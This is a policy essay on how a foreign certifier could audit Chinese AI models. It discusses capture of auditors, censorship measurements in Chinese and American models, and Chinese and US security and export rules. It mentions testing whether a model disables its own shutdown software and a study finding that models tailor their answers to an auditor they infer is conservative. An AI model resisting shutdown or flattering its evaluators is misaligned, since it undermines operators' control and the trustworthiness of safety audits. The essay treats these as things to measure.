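*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the institute to a small group of well-connected experts. The group included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who has warned that AI could eliminate humanity; Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council; and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Several Chinese institutions had been competing to become the national institute, and a network let the government support all of them without having to choose one.

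The relationship between China's new AI safety institute and the state is unclear. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) found no clear sign that the institute was a government office, though some of its members sit under ministries and all are subject to state supervision. An official of the NDRC, China's planning agency, later publicly confirmed that the institute had government backing.

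In mid-2025 the Chinese association had no apparent staff or budget of its own, while Britain's institute had more than 100 staff and a budget of £50 million a year. The association used Tsinghua's address and telephone number, and its website was only in English. Its name also varies with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

This is why analysts see the association as a way of talking to foreigners. The Communist Party leadership's 2024 call for AI oversight led many observers to expect an institute that would test Chinese models. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, based on the study by Singer and colleagues, calls the association "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system". Several members test models, but the association itself still did not in 2026, according to Asia Society.

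In July 2026 the association brought more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants to a closed-door evening meeting in Shanghai on frontier AI evaluation, safety standards and cooperation. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, 2026) describes the meeting. The association could introduce a foreign certifier to almost everyone in China who works on frontier risks, but it has no evident power to approve a certificate or make a developer open its files.

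Yao argued that evening that open methods, shared standards and reproducible evaluations build trust. If anyone can repeat a test and get the same answer, it matters much less who owns the tester. Repeatable tests could largely replace an argument about independence for the hypothetical developer's open-weight models, but not for its private model, because outsiders can't access it to repeat the test.

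### The case for leaving it to the state

Chinese officials have serious arguments for keeping assurance in state hands, one of which is accountability. If a certified chatbot gave dangerous advice to patients in Chengdu, their families would complain to the authorities, not to the foreign non-profit that certified it. A minister can dismiss the head of a state laboratory, but a foreign non-profit's directors answer mainly to donors.

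State bodies also have more staff and better access to information. The China Software Testing Center alone has sixty times the minimum certification staff of the hypothetical subsidiary. A ministry can request incident records from every company in an industry, while a private certifier sees only its own clients' files. This argument is weaker for frontier risks, because Asia Society finds that Beijing still has no clearly empowered evaluator of them, and that its technical institutions do not appear to have the links with cybersecurity and biosecurity bodies that testing under classified conditions would require.

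Beijing also distrusts foreign private power, and it can point to American behaviour as a reason. In March 2025 the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the association's founders, on its Entity List, which restricts trade with listed organisations. American AI companies work closely with US security agencies, so an official in Beijing could reasonably wonder where a foreign auditor's notes on a Chinese model's weaknesses would end up. The FCC moved against UL's Chinese joint venture over its ties to the Chinese state, and China could apply the same standard to an American certifier.

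The argument for an independent certifier is that the state has a conflict of interest. A ministry that has spent years promoting a national champion will be embarrassed if its laboratory fails the company's model. An anonymous warning gives such a ministry a convenient compromise. A foreign certifier has no such reason to protect the company, so the bank in Frankfurt would probably give its opinion more weight. Private certifiers, however, have a weakness that state laboratories with a fixed budget can avoid.

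### When the client chooses and pays

Under the Regulations, anyone may commission a certificate from any lawful certifier. A developer can therefore ask three certifiers for quotations and hire the one that seems most lenient, without having to offer a bribe. Certifiers know that a reputation for strictness loses them business, and the strict ones shrink over the years.

The best evidence of the damage comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there with 473 plants. Under the existing system, auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random half of the plants, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool,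 and had engineers repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report a polluting plant as compliant, and the plants then cut their pollution.

China has this problem too. The market regulator's plan for 2025 to 2030 lists the certification industry's weak public credibility among the main difficulties it wants to overcome, according to LexisNexis China's *SAMR Issues the Action Plan for Enhancing Professional Competence in Quality Certification* (2025). Shanghai's market regulator (上海市市场监督管理局) told its inspectors to look for abuses in 2025 that included the trade in certificates.

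The threat to the certifier's independence would be greater in AI because there are so few clients. On the earlier figures, the certifier's subsidiary needs three frontier audits a year to cover its wages. If it has three clients, each provides a third of its income, and losing one after failing it could mean dismissing three or four of its ten specialists.

The Gujarat remedy requires someone to run the pool. An industry alliance or a group of foreign buyers could collect equal fees from several developers and assign the certifiers, though the developers would have to give up choosing their own. Without a pool, the certifier can still demand its fee in advance and reserve the right to publish every result, including the fact that a developer ended an audit early. Donors could cover the certifier's fixed costs so that it can afford to lose a client, but they would have to hold no shares in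 AI companies, or Article 13 would become a problem again.

### American inspectors and Chinese auditors

Foreign inspectors have won access to sensitive files in China before, in a dispute over company accounts. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Chinese companies raised money in New York for years while Beijing, citing sovereignty and secrecy, kept the board from properly inspecting their auditors.

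The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of December 2020 barred a company's shares from trading in the United States if the board could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later cut the period to two years. In December 2021 the board determined that it could not inspect audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. Around 250 Chinese companies, worth roughly $1 trillion in early 2023, then faced a deadline to avoid the trading ban.

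On 26 August 2022 the board signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. The agreement let the board choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese side, see complete working papers and interview the staff involved. Beijing also got concessions. The inspectors worked in Hong Kong, and the Chinese regulator stressed that the board would receive documents through it and that its officials would assist at interviews.

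More than 30 inspectors spent nine weeks there that autumn. In December 2022 the board found that it had obtained complete access, and it withdrew its earlier determination. The first results, published in May 2023, covered eight audits, four by KPMG Huazhen and four by PwC Hong Kong. In seven of them, including all four by KPMG Huazhen, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion.

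The December 2022 decision still stood in 2025, and no Chinese company had lost its listing under the Act. The arrangement remains fragile because the board can reverse its decision whenever China obstructs its work. The board has also faced opposition in the United States, where House Republicans tried in 2025 to merge it into the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the provision did not pass the Senate.

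The board was independent of the auditors it inspected, though hardly of its home government, since it enforced American law. It chose which files to inspect and published the results. A levy on listed companies and brokers funded it, so no audit firm could reduce its income by switching to another inspector.

### Labour auditors in Xinjiang

Labour auditors check factories for the brands that buy from them, and the brand or the factory usually pays them. By 2020, researchers and journalists had documented state programmes in Xinjiang that coerced Uyghurs and other minorities into factory work. Beijing denies the coercion. In July 2020 the US government warned companies not to rely on audits alone in Xinjiang. It cited reports that the authorities had detained or threatened auditors and made them use government interpreters, and that workers under surveillance could not speak freely.

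In September 2020 five organisations, including Bureau Veritas of France, TÜV SÜD of Germany and RINA of Italy, confirmed they would no longer carry out labour audits in the region. The Better Cotton Initiative, which licenses cotton farms, ended its fieldwork there the next month. In 2021 the Chinese authorities closed the Shenzhen affiliate of Verité, an American labour rights non-profit.

Volkswagen later commissioned an audit under those conditions, and it proved to be of little value. The 2023 review covered the Urumqi plant of Volkswagen's joint venture with the state-owned carmaker SAIC. The reviewers interviewed about 40 of the 197 workers and reported no sign of forced labour. Staff at the German consultancy in charge publicly distanced themselves from the project. It then emerged that the Chinese law firm involved had streamed the interviews live to its head office, so they were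 not confidential. Volkswagen left the plant in 2024.

The labour auditors had very little leverage. An adverse finding would have implicated the Chinese state in a serious crime, whereas a finding that KPMG Huazhen had checked invoices poorly did not implicate the government. Beijing also benefited from the inspections in Hong Kong because Chinese companies kept their listings, but it had no similar incentive to let outsiders question Uyghur workers in private. Since June 2022, US law has presumed that goods from Xinjiang involve forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise, so even an honest audit has little commercial value.

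Leaving was still the right decision for the auditors. They lost some business but kept their names off reports that nobody should have believed.

### What an AI certifier could threaten

A private AI certifier's only sanction is to refuse or withdraw its certificate. By the earlier estimate, a basic audit pays for itself if it brings in six extra contracts worth $600,000 in profit, so losing the certificate might cost the developer a few times that. The shares at stake in the audit dispute were worth around $1 trillion. Market value and yearly profit aren't directly comparable, but the certifier's threat is still tiny next to that, and it would hurt one company instead of the officials who control access.

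A foreign regulator could supply the missing leverage. The European Union is a natural candidate because it already imposes binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. If it accepted only evaluations by bodies that choose their own tests and publish their own results, several large Chinese developers would at once want Beijing to allow such evaluations. This would somewhat resemble the situation in 2022, but the pressure would be weaker because Chinese developers earn much of their money at home and Europeans can download open weights whatever the regulator decides. A certifier that relied on such a rule would also have to show that it was not simply the regulator's agent.

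The subject of the audit matters as much as the leverage. Whether a model disables its shutdown software is a commercial and technical question, so testing for it is much more like inspecting a company's accounts than inspecting a labour camp. A developer can fail that test without any official losing face. An audit of how the police use the same model would immediately run into the difficulties of auditing in Xinjiang.

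The certifier should therefore decide before its first audit what would make it leave. Reasonable conditions would include officials sitting in on staff interviews, a partner refusing to publish a failed result, and the developer choosing which versions of the model the auditors may see. The certifier must also be able to afford to leave. Bureau Veritas and TÜV SÜD could give up work in Xinjiang because they had customers worldwide, but a subsidiary with three Chinese clients and a $1 million payroll would find leaving far harder.

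## Writing criteria where values differ

The foreign certifier and Chinese officials could probably agree that a model should not disable its own shutdown software. Agreeing on what a chatbot should tell people about Chinese politics would be much harder, because Chinese law requires some refusals that a bank in Frankfurt might consider faults. The certifier therefore has to decide whether its criteria will cover political speech and civil rights.

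### What governments want from AI governance

The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is the fullest statement of Beijing's position. In it, China asks countries to develop AI for people's wellbeing and to respect one another's sovereignty. It opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or to interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order". It also wants all countries, whatever their political system, to have "equal rights to develop and use AI". The text lists democracy and freedom among humanity's common values, but the Chinese government describes its own one-party system as a democracy, so a certifier can't infer much from the word "democracy".

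Later statements add practical projects and say more about development. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) proposes joint laboratories, shared datasets and "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping announced a World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members. According to *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026), he also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, presumably with American trade restrictions in mind. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (Beijing Review, 2026) calls for balancing development and security, and for urgent action on the uneven distribution of resources and power. The statement also supports stronger safeguards for frontier models, according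 to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026).

The West has no single position to compare with China's. Du (2025), in *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, compared policy documents from 2017 to 2024 and described the EU's approach as rights-based, the American one as market-driven and the Chinese one as state-centric. These labels are rough, because the EU's AI Act is also a market law, meant to make the single market work better while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights such as privacy.

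The AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, call for inclusive growth as well as respect for human rights and democratic values. Ministers in its AI partnership, GPAI (2026), say their mission is to champion "human-centric" AI that promotes growth. In 2019, China and the other G20 governments endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD's, including the reference to human rights and democratic values.

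American policy has moved furthest from the others. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is mainly about winning a race. It promises to protect free speech and American values, and it directs CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the White House also required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors that month. The United States therefore has its own rule on the political content of AI, although it applies to government purchases and does not restrict what the public may read.

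### Shared and disputed values

Human control is the easiest value to agree on. China wants to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", the EU requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and the American plan calls for research on controlling AI. They may disagree about who should have that control. The certifier can avoid that question by testing whether an authorised operator can stop the system without interference from the model.

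Governments also agree on protecting children and preventing fraud. China's 2025 plan calls for special attention to the rights and interests of women and children. The EU bans AI that exploits people's vulnerability because of their age, and a 2025 US law punishes publishing intimate deepfakes, with heavier penalties if they show a minor. China passed a law against telephone and online fraud in 2022, and American regulators have restricted robocalls that use AI-generated voices. No government is likely to object if a model fails certification for cloning a grandson's voice to defraud his grandmother.

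On other subjects, the governments disagree about substance:

| Subject | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political speech | Bans AI output that threatens state power, national unity or social stability | Protects freedom of expression, with limits on illegal content such as hate speech | Protects almost all political speech from government restriction |
| Surveillance | Allows cameras that identify people in public places where public security requires them | Bans social scoring and most live facial recognition by police in public places | Has no comparable federal ban |
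| Sovereignty | Expects foreign AI to obey local law and stay out of internal affairs | Applies its own rules to any company that sells AI in the EU | Promotes American AI abroad and tests Chinese models for propaganda |
| Development | Treats it as an equal right of all countries | Pursues growth within the limits of fundamental rights | Restricts exports of some advanced chips to China |

Countries with different values are more likely to sign a text if its wording is vague. In February 2026, 88 countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration on AI, and ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) lists the United States among them. In the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, the countries promise cooperation "while respecting national sovereignty", a phrase that would fit in a Chinese government statement. The United States could accept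 it because no country had to define what respecting sovereignty requires.

A certifier has to define its terms. China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms told companies to "actively transmit positive energy", and Singer and Sheehan count this among the provisions too vague to enforce. A criterion that a model must "respect democratic values" would be no easier to enforce, because an auditor needs something to count, such as how often a model refuses a question.

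### Refusals and official narratives in Chinese models

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five models from outside China refused more than 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

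The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weak technology can't fully explain it. Pan and Xu caution that their study does not prove regulation caused the refusals. Most of the models they studied also date from 2023.

In a newer experiment, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, changing only the city names and the word for the government in each request. In English, the four main Chinese models refused 86.1% of requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for instance, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city but refused to for Chinese cities. The Chinese models refused to help even with peaceful mobilisation in support of the government more than half the time, which suggests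 that they react to organising as well as to dissent.

However, counting refusals is not enough, because models can also deflect, for example by sending the user to official channels. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models deflected in 23% of their political answers, compared with 2% of their English answers. An auditor who looked only for the words "I can't help with that" would miss many of these cases.

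The US government instead measures how often models agree with official Chinese narratives. In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found that it agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. An earlier evaluation by NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American reference models did. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* connects that evaluation with the Action Plan. The US is China's rival and chose the talking points, so a certifier should not simply adopt the scores. The difference between languages is more useful because both scores come from the same model and test.

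Where the censorship happens also matters. In early 2025, *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* tested DeepSeek-R1 on 646 sensitive topics in Chinese through DeepSeek's own service.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the service sometimes returned an error message, "Content Exists Risk", instead of an answer. The message seems to come from a filter on the service, so a company that downloaded the weights would probably not encounter it.

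Other refusals come from the model itself, but they may disappear when someone trains a new model on its answers. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how the American company CTGT trained a smaller model on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash. The DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the smaller model answered that the evidence shows they existed. CTGT tested only one pair of models, on 152 pairs of prompts. Still, a certificate should name the exact version, language and service that the certifier tested.

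### Political slant in American models

American models have political leanings too. Stray and colleagues asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 disputed issues, such as abortion and gun control. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT's ordinary answers averaged 0.72 among people on the liberal side of an issue and 0.60 among those on the conservative side. Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned the same way, while Grok scored almost equally with both sides. When GPT had to give one short paragraph to each side, its scores were 0.69 and 0.68, so developers can remove much of the slant.

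*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) compares how favourably 19 models described 3,991 political figures. The descriptions differed by the models' region of origin, but American models also differed from one another on progressive values, and Chinese models differed by whether they were meant for the home market or for users abroad.

These leanings are hard to measure well. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models all leaned left on standard tests, with DeepSeek-R1 tied for furthest left. But their answers moved considerably to the right when the person asking seemed to be conservative. A certifier whose prompts reveal its identity may therefore be partly measuring the model's sycophancy.

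A slanted answer is also a different fault from a refusal. An American who dislikes GPT's answer on gun control can ask for the other side's arguments and will normally get them. OpenAI is legally free to change the answer, whereas a Chinese company with a public chatbot would break the law if it removed certain refusals. But American companies' tools can also obstruct discussion of Chinese politics. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that OpenAI's moderation filter flagged sensitive Chinese topics more often than any other category, most commonly for "violence". Such a filter can wrongly flag a question about a massacre as a violent request.

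### One question on three certificates

Suppose the certifier asks the hypothetical developer's chatbot, 20 times in Chinese and 20 times in English, what happened around Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989. Chinese troops killed hundreds of people in Beijing that night, perhaps many more, and the authorities have suppressed discussion of it ever since. The chatbot refuses every time in Chinese and 17 times in English. It answers 39 of 40 questions about the killing of protesters in Gwangju, South Korea, in 1980, so it can evidently discuss such events. It does well in every other test.

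If the certifier makes civil rights a condition of passing, the developer gets no certificate, only a report:

> The model was not certified. It met the technical safety requirements but not the political information requirement. It refused 37 of 40 questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown and 1 of 40 about Gwangju.

A buyer would learn a lot from this. But the developer can't correct the fault in its Chinese service without breaking Chinese law, so every honest audit of that service would reach the same result. A licensed certifier also probably couldn't use the criterion in China, because the CNCA restricts rules that involve national security or political organisations.

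If the certifier leaves civil rights out, the refusals disappear from view:

> Certified for technical safety: resistance to misuse in cyberattacks, and operator control. Not assessed: political and historical information, freedom of expression, surveillance.

Governments already publish narrow assessments of this kind. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the Chinese model reached step 17 of 32, on average, in a simulated attack on a company network, and does not assess its politics. A logo with the word "safe" would not make the limits of an assessment clear as this title does, so the certifier needs to print the sentence about what it did not assess.

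With separate modules, the certifier would report both results without letting one decide the other:

> The system is certified for technical safety (Module 1) but does not meet the requirement for political information (Module 2). It refused all 20 questions asked in Chinese about Tiananmen in 1989 and 17 of the 20 asked in English. It refused 1 of 40 questions about Gwangju in 1980.

The two modules can come from different offices. The Chinese partner could issue the hospital in Chengdu a certificate for Module 1, with a note that it covers nothing else. The foreign certifier could publish Module 2 abroad as an outside rating, and the bank in Frankfurt would then see both.

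Module 2 should apply to every developer, or it will look like a punishment reserved for Chinese ones. The fairest version would compare matched questions about many countries, as Liu and colleagues did with political activities, and limit the difference in refusal rates to perhaps ten percentage points. Some American models might also fail, since the four that Liu and colleagues tested refused 22.9% of requests set in China and none set in a foreign democracy.

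Deciding which module a criterion belongs in takes some judgement, but it helps to ask whether governments would claim an exemption for themselves. None openly claims a right to defraud people, but many claim exemptions for surveillance, including European governments, since the AI Act does not cover systems used only for national security. Surveillance therefore belongs in Module 2. Ethnic discrimination is less clear, because China's documents oppose it, but an official might still defend software that picks out Uyghur faces as a public security measure.

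The certifier must also prevent political refusals from improving the score in Module 1. Suppose it asks two models for the same 100 pieces of propaganda, 40 of them critical of China. The first model refuses half of the requests on every subject, or 50 in total. The second refuses all 40 about China and half of the remaining 60, or 70 in total. The second model seems 20 points safer, although it is no better at recognising propaganda.

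*InfoOps Bench* (2026), a benchmark for influence operations, attributes part of the apparent caution of two Chinese developers' models to censorship. Ten of the 19 models it tested treated claims critical of China much like other political claims. Claude Opus 5 complied with requests for claims critical of China more often (83%) than with requests for harmless claims (70%). To avoid counting censorship as caution, a certifier could score requests about China separately.

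### Approval, access and foreign values

Human rights groups could reasonably object that a certificate without civil rights criteria lends approval to censorship. The developer will use the logo in its advertisements without mentioning what the certifier did not assess. Supporters of a narrow certificate might reply that nobody takes an electrical safety mark on a television as approval of the news it shows. This comparison is limited because a chatbot's answers are the developer's product, whereas a television maker doesn't write the programmes.

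The objection therefore holds for a general "safe AI" mark but is much weaker against one that specifies what was tested, such as "tested for operator control". The certifier should also refuse any contract that stops it from publishing criticism elsewhere. If it agreed to stay silent about Tiananmen in return for access, the omission would then amount to helping with the censorship.

The opposite worry is that including political criteria will end the certifier's access to Chinese developers. Separate modules reduce this risk but don't remove it. An official who reads the foreign certifier's report on Tiananmen may not care that another office issued it, and the developer may decide the certificate is no longer worth the trouble. The loss would be serious because the certifier can't examine the developer's strongest private model for dangerous capabilities without its cooperation.

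Censorship in public models is already fairly well documented, and researchers measured it without the developers' cooperation. If the certifier had to choose, it would contribute more by testing the private model than by adding another study of refusals. It could leave Module 2 to an independent university group and cite the group's results next to its own. That would look slightly evasive, but buyers would still get the information.

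Beijing would probably object that a foreign private body has no right to impose its values on Chinese companies. The certifier can point out that seeking a certificate is voluntary and that China endorsed the G20 principles. It can also cite China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which wants companies to "strictly abide" by other countries' laws when they supply AI there. On that principle, buyers in Germany may ask for a chatbot that suits German law and expectations, including a willingness to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown.

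These replies are less convincing for a service inside China, where the certifier would be judging answers given to Chinese users under Chinese law. Those users have given it no mandate, though they had little say in the state's criteria either. The certifier could ask them which answers they approve of, as Stray and colleagues asked Americans on both sides of each issue. But foreign organisations need official approval to run social surveys in China, and people may not feel free to say what they think a chatbot should tell them about Tiananmen.

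## Examining a model under national security rules

The foreign certifier most wants to examine the developer's private model, which is also what national security rules protect most closely. Chinese law limits what the developer may hand over, and if the certifier is American, US law limits what it may send back. Legislators in both countries wrote these rules mostly with spies, weapons and trade rivals in mind, so applying them to a safety audit takes a fair amount of guesswork.

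### What counts as national security in China

In April 2014 Xi Jinping introduced the doctrine of "comprehensive national security", which covers far more than defence and espionage. Xi listed 11 fields, and officials now count about 20, including food, finance, culture, data and AI. Article 3 of the 2015 National Security Law puts the main ones in a rough order. The people's security is the purpose of the work, political security is its foundation and economic security its basis, while military, cultural and social security have a supporting role. Political security chiefly means keeping the Communist Party in power.

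AI safety has no fixed place in this order. A chatbot that questions the Party's right to rule threatens political security, so preventing this ranks near the top. A model that disables its shutdown software falls under AI security, a later addition, at least until officials believe such a model could take down a power grid. The national standard for chatbots has detailed tests for political content and none for loss of control, which fits this pattern.

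The breadth of the doctrine matters more to a certifier than the ranking, because an official can treat a shutdown test as a national security matter without connecting it to spies or weapons.

Beijing also wants to promote AI development. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi pairs calls for openness with calls for control, and that China's 2023 regulation on generative AI commits the state to "equal emphasis on development and security". Similarly, Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* explains that the new Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law requires the state to support AI innovation while strengthening risk prevention and security supervision, but sets no detailed duties for companies. Officials can therefore favor either development or security in a particular case.

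### Secrets, data and espionage

The state secrets law, revised in 2024, covers science and technology as well as defence and diplomacy. Companies cannot always tell in advance what is secret, because the secrecy authorities decide unclear cases. Xue Feng, an American geologist, helped his employer buy a commercial database of Chinese oil wells. The authorities reportedly classified the database only after the sale, and in 2010 a Beijing court sentenced him to eight years in prison. An auditor who copied training records could face similar charges if officials later decided the records revealed something about a military customer.

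The Data Security Law of 2021 sorts data by the harm that its misuse could cause. "Core data" concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy and other major public interests, and receives the strictest protection. "Important data" ranks next, and a company must pass a CAC security assessment before sending it abroad. In March 2024, the CAC limited this duty to data that an authority has identified as important, either by notifying the company or by publishing a list.

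Personal information has separate thresholds. Sending the sensitive information of 10,000 people abroad within a year normally requires an assessment, and a popular service's chat logs could quickly reach that number.

Article 36 of the same law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. A private certifier is neither, but a foreign regulator that reads its report may ask for the evidence behind it. If the European AI Office asked for the test logs, the developer would have to find out whether the office counts as a law enforcement agency. China and the United States settled a similar question about company audits in 2022 through an agreement between governments, which a non-profit certifier cannot negotiate.

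The Counter-Espionage Law is the most worrying for individuals. Since July 2023, its definition of espionage has included obtaining "documents, data, materials and items" related to national security and interests, even if they are not state secrets. The law does not define this category. Officers investigating a case can search electronic devices and prevent people from leaving the country.

Police had already moved against foreign research firms before the revision took effect:

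- In March 2023 they raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American due diligence firm, and detained five Chinese employees. The city's statistics bureau later fined the firm about $1.5 million for conducting surveys without approval. News that the five were free came two years after the raid.
- In April they questioned staff of the consultancy Bain in Shanghai.
- In May they raided several offices of Capvision, which pays experts to talk to investors and other clients. State television accused it of helping foreign clients obtain sensitive information, some of it about the defence industry.

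A certifier's work looks uncomfortably similar to a due diligence firm's, since both question insiders, read internal records and report to foreigners. The developer invites the certifier, whereas due diligence firms often investigate companies without their consent, though the developer's consent does not bind the Ministry of State Security.

### China's proposed export controls

China keeps a catalogue of export-controlled technologies. According to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, prohibited technologies cannot be exported, restricted ones need a licence, and unlisted ones can be exported once the exporter registers the contract.

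On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The consultation ran until 15 November.

Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, describes the proposed tests for large models. The draft would prohibit exporting one trained on China's core data. It would restrict a model trained on important data, or one that meets any of these conditions:

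- Its training took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its capabilities rank among the world's top ten.

These conditions can give different answers for the same model. Engineers estimate training operations as roughly six times the number of parameters active for each token (a word or piece of a word), multiplied by the number of tokens. Suppose the hypothetical developer's private model has 2.2 trillion parameters, uses 60 billion of them at a time, and trains on 40 trillion tokens. The estimate is

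6 × (6 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵

That is only about a seventh of the threshold, but the model is still restricted because of its total size. A much smaller model could also be restricted if it performed very well, though it is unclear whose ranking would count.

The controls exempt technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, which matters a great deal to the certifier. Rong therefore expects little effect on DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights are public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which has more than 2 trillion parameters, is closed and does not qualify for this exemption. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) adds that developers who publish weights in future could get automatic licences.

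The controls do not cover online access either. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) reports that the ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Foreigners may use even a restricted model through an API, a website or an app. Installing that model on a foreign customer's servers would need a licence, although the developer could get one automatically for lower-risk cases such as its own cloud abroad. Automatic licences would also cover work on international standards and joint research that uses foreign resources. Safety certification is not on that list, though a certifier could try to present an audit as joint research.

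This is milder than some companies had feared. In July, officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to limit foreign access to China's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). They also discussed tougher penalties for AI technology theft under national security law.

Part of the October announcement already applies. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, a company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use there, or comes under foreign control. It must name the recipient, the country, the purpose and the expected price. Yicai quotes the ministry telling exporters to judge for themselves whether they must register. A cautious developer would presumably register in doubtful cases, or not send the model.

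Registration does seem to work for ordinary business. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed it for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), which cites an account linked to state television. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that the same account assured AI companies they could carry on commercially "as usual".

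The draft's export rules would also complicate tests for cyberattack capabilities. They would prohibit exporting technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities. Evaluators sometimes want a version of a model with its refusals removed and extra training in hacking, to see the worst that an attacker could do with it. A developer that made such a version for the certifier might be creating technology that the draft would bar it from exporting.

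### What an American certifier may share

US export rules restrict advanced AI chips, so an American certifier could not simply ship its best test computers to a subsidiary in Shanghai. The rules also restrict technical information. Giving controlled technology to a Chinese citizen can count as an export to China even if both people are in Boston.

Published information is generally exempt. An American certifier therefore faces less legal risk if it publishes its tests, but the developer could then train its model on the questions. Secret test questions about biological weapons are more useful, but an American lawyer would have to check them before anyone in China could see them.

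The Entity List tightens these limits for particular companies. The US government added Z.ai to the list in January 2025, so American exporters need a licence to send it almost anything the rules cover. That could include a confidential memo explaining how to repair a dangerous weakness, but probably not a public report about the same weakness. The US government exempts vulnerability disclosure from its controls on hacking technology, but this is unlikely to help with a model that resists shutdown, because a vulnerability normally means a software flaw that an attacker can exploit.

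American officials have also tried to control model weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule covering closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure that China's draft now uses. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

The dispute over distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, makes an audit even more delicate. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, September 2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. One unnamed American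 official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one reason among several.

An auditor with full access to a company's training records could determine where the training data came from, which gives the company a strong reason to refuse. Even if the certifier promised confidentiality, an American court could order it to hand over its notes. The certifier could agree in the contract not to examine the data's origin, and say so on the certificate. This would leave a gap in the audit, since a model trained on another model's answers can also pick up that model's faults.

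Grading the answers is another problem. Evaluators often have a strong model mark thousands of responses. A certifier that gave the Chinese developer an American model's detailed comments on each one would be supplying material for distillation. Anthropic also bars companies under majority Chinese ownership from using its models, so a Chinese partner could not mark the answers with Claude. An open-weight model would be a safer choice.

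A certifier based in Geneva would have fewer of these difficulties, though American rules would still apply to any American chips or technology it used.

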